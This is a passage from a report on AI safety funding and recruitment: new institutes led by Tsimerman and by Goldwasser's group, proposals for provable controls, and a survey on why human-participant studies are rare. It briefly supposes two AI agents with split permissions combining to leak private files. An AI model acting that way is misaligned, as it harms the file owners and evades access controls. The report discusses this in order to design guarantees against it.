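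Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose to remove the boundary by defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased loan decision or a pandemic. They argue that a field's boundaries influence whose work gets read and which experts governments consult. A donor who considers extinction the greatest risk would presumably go on funding the same projects under the broader definition. It would have more effect on which advisers governments choose, because the label "AI safety expert" is now influential there.

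### Recruiting mathematicians and cryptographers

Donors have also drawn people from subjects with no previous connection to AI. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he then announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. The year before, he had co-written a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI leads to the deaths of most or all people. In one scenario, AI systems are indifferent to people and crowd out food production.

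He changed his plans within weeks. In September he and Andrew Critch, of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* reports that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other subjects, and will begin its first research term in January. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million, which it approved in 12 days. If 40 theorists cost $150,000 a year each, the grant would last 20 months. The institute is still looking for other donors.

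Tsimerman had already decided to work on AI safety before he received the grant. The grant let him do so outside a company and bring other theorists with him, so its effect depends on whether those theorists would otherwise have stayed in their own subjects.

Tsimerman thinks present methods are too loose. In an interview summarised by Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he said that developers ask a model to be good, check whether it is, and more or less stop there if it stays good for long enough. He would prefer strict conditions that a model can't get around. For example, a program handling a company's accounts might be unable to move money until a separate system confirmed that a person had approved the payment. He admitted that this is much easier to say than to do.

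His own career is some evidence that outsiders can help, because he used a concept from mathematical logic to make progress on problems in geometry. In AI safety, though, the hard part is often deciding what to prove. AI systems can now prove many theorems themselves, so mathematicians may contribute most by finding the right definitions.

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They point out that people once designed codes by trial and error, patching each one when somebody broke it. In the 1980s Goldwasser and others defined security precisely. For example, if an eavesdropper knows that an encrypted message says either "yes" or "no", the code is secure if she can do no better than guess which, using any practical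 amount of computing. Cryptographers could then prove that a code met the definition, provided that some mathematical problem was as hard as they believed.

RESI's founders want definitions and proofs of this kind for AI, because tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. They also want to know whether guarantees survive when people combine systems. For example, one AI agent may be able to read private files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can.

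The comparison between AI safety and cryptography is weakest in how each field defines failure. An eavesdropper either learns something about the message or does not, whereas people disagree about what counts as harm. Cryptographers also design their own codes, while a model's behaviour comes from training, which its developers only partly understand. Proofs are therefore more likely to work for the controls around a model, such as file permissions, than for the model's goals.

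Economists and philosophers have had similar offers. Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI pays partly for new programmes on the economics of AI, and Britain's Alignment Project includes economists among its many kinds of researcher. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety ran a fellowship for philosophers, whose fellows included Kirk-Giannini. He later argued for a wider definition of the field than many of its donors use, which suggests that recruits do not simply adopt their funders' views. Some recruits may only relabel their existing work, as reviewers feared after the Future of Life Institute's first grants, but a mathematician who leaves a university post for a new institute has clearly changed direction.

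### Research with human participants

Social scientists have benefited less. Some questions about AI, such as whether long conversations with a chatbot leave lonely users more isolated, need evidence from people. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why such studies are rare. In every discipline they compared, researchers wanted to do more of this work than they were doing.

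Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. After losing a major grant, one researcher had to abandon a fully planned neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Each figure comes from a single interview, and the second almost certainly excludes salaries. Even so, a funder who counts papers per dollar will nearly always choose the computational work.

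Some of the resistance comes from researchers themselves. Those with technical backgrounds rated human methods less useful than social scientists did, and they collaborated least with other disciplines. They had some good reasons. Several interviewees thought existing experiments were badly designed, and a company may replace a model before a study of it is finished. Prestige also matters. One doctoral student, whose adviser was interested only in better test scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the human questions in a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

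Bo and colleagues suggest that funders discourage research on people by describing their calls in technical terms, and name OpenAI's Superalignment grants and the Alignment Project as examples. The criticism fits the Alignment Project less well, because it invited cognitive scientists and economists. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and most of their interviewees had some experience with human research, as do all the paper's authors. The interviewees were therefore probably more favourable to such research than the field as a whole. However, Silva and Oduro found that about 1% of safety papers included a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, which supports the main finding.

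The shortage matters most to governments. An interviewee who works on AI policy said the studies policymakers need do not exist yet. Coefficient Giving could have paid for 33 studies at $300,000 each with the money it gave Tsimerman's institute, but it would also have needed researchers who know how to run them. Bo and colleagues warn against simply requiring human participants in every project, because researchers not trained to run such studies might add a few volunteers for show, which Bo and colleagues call "human-washing".
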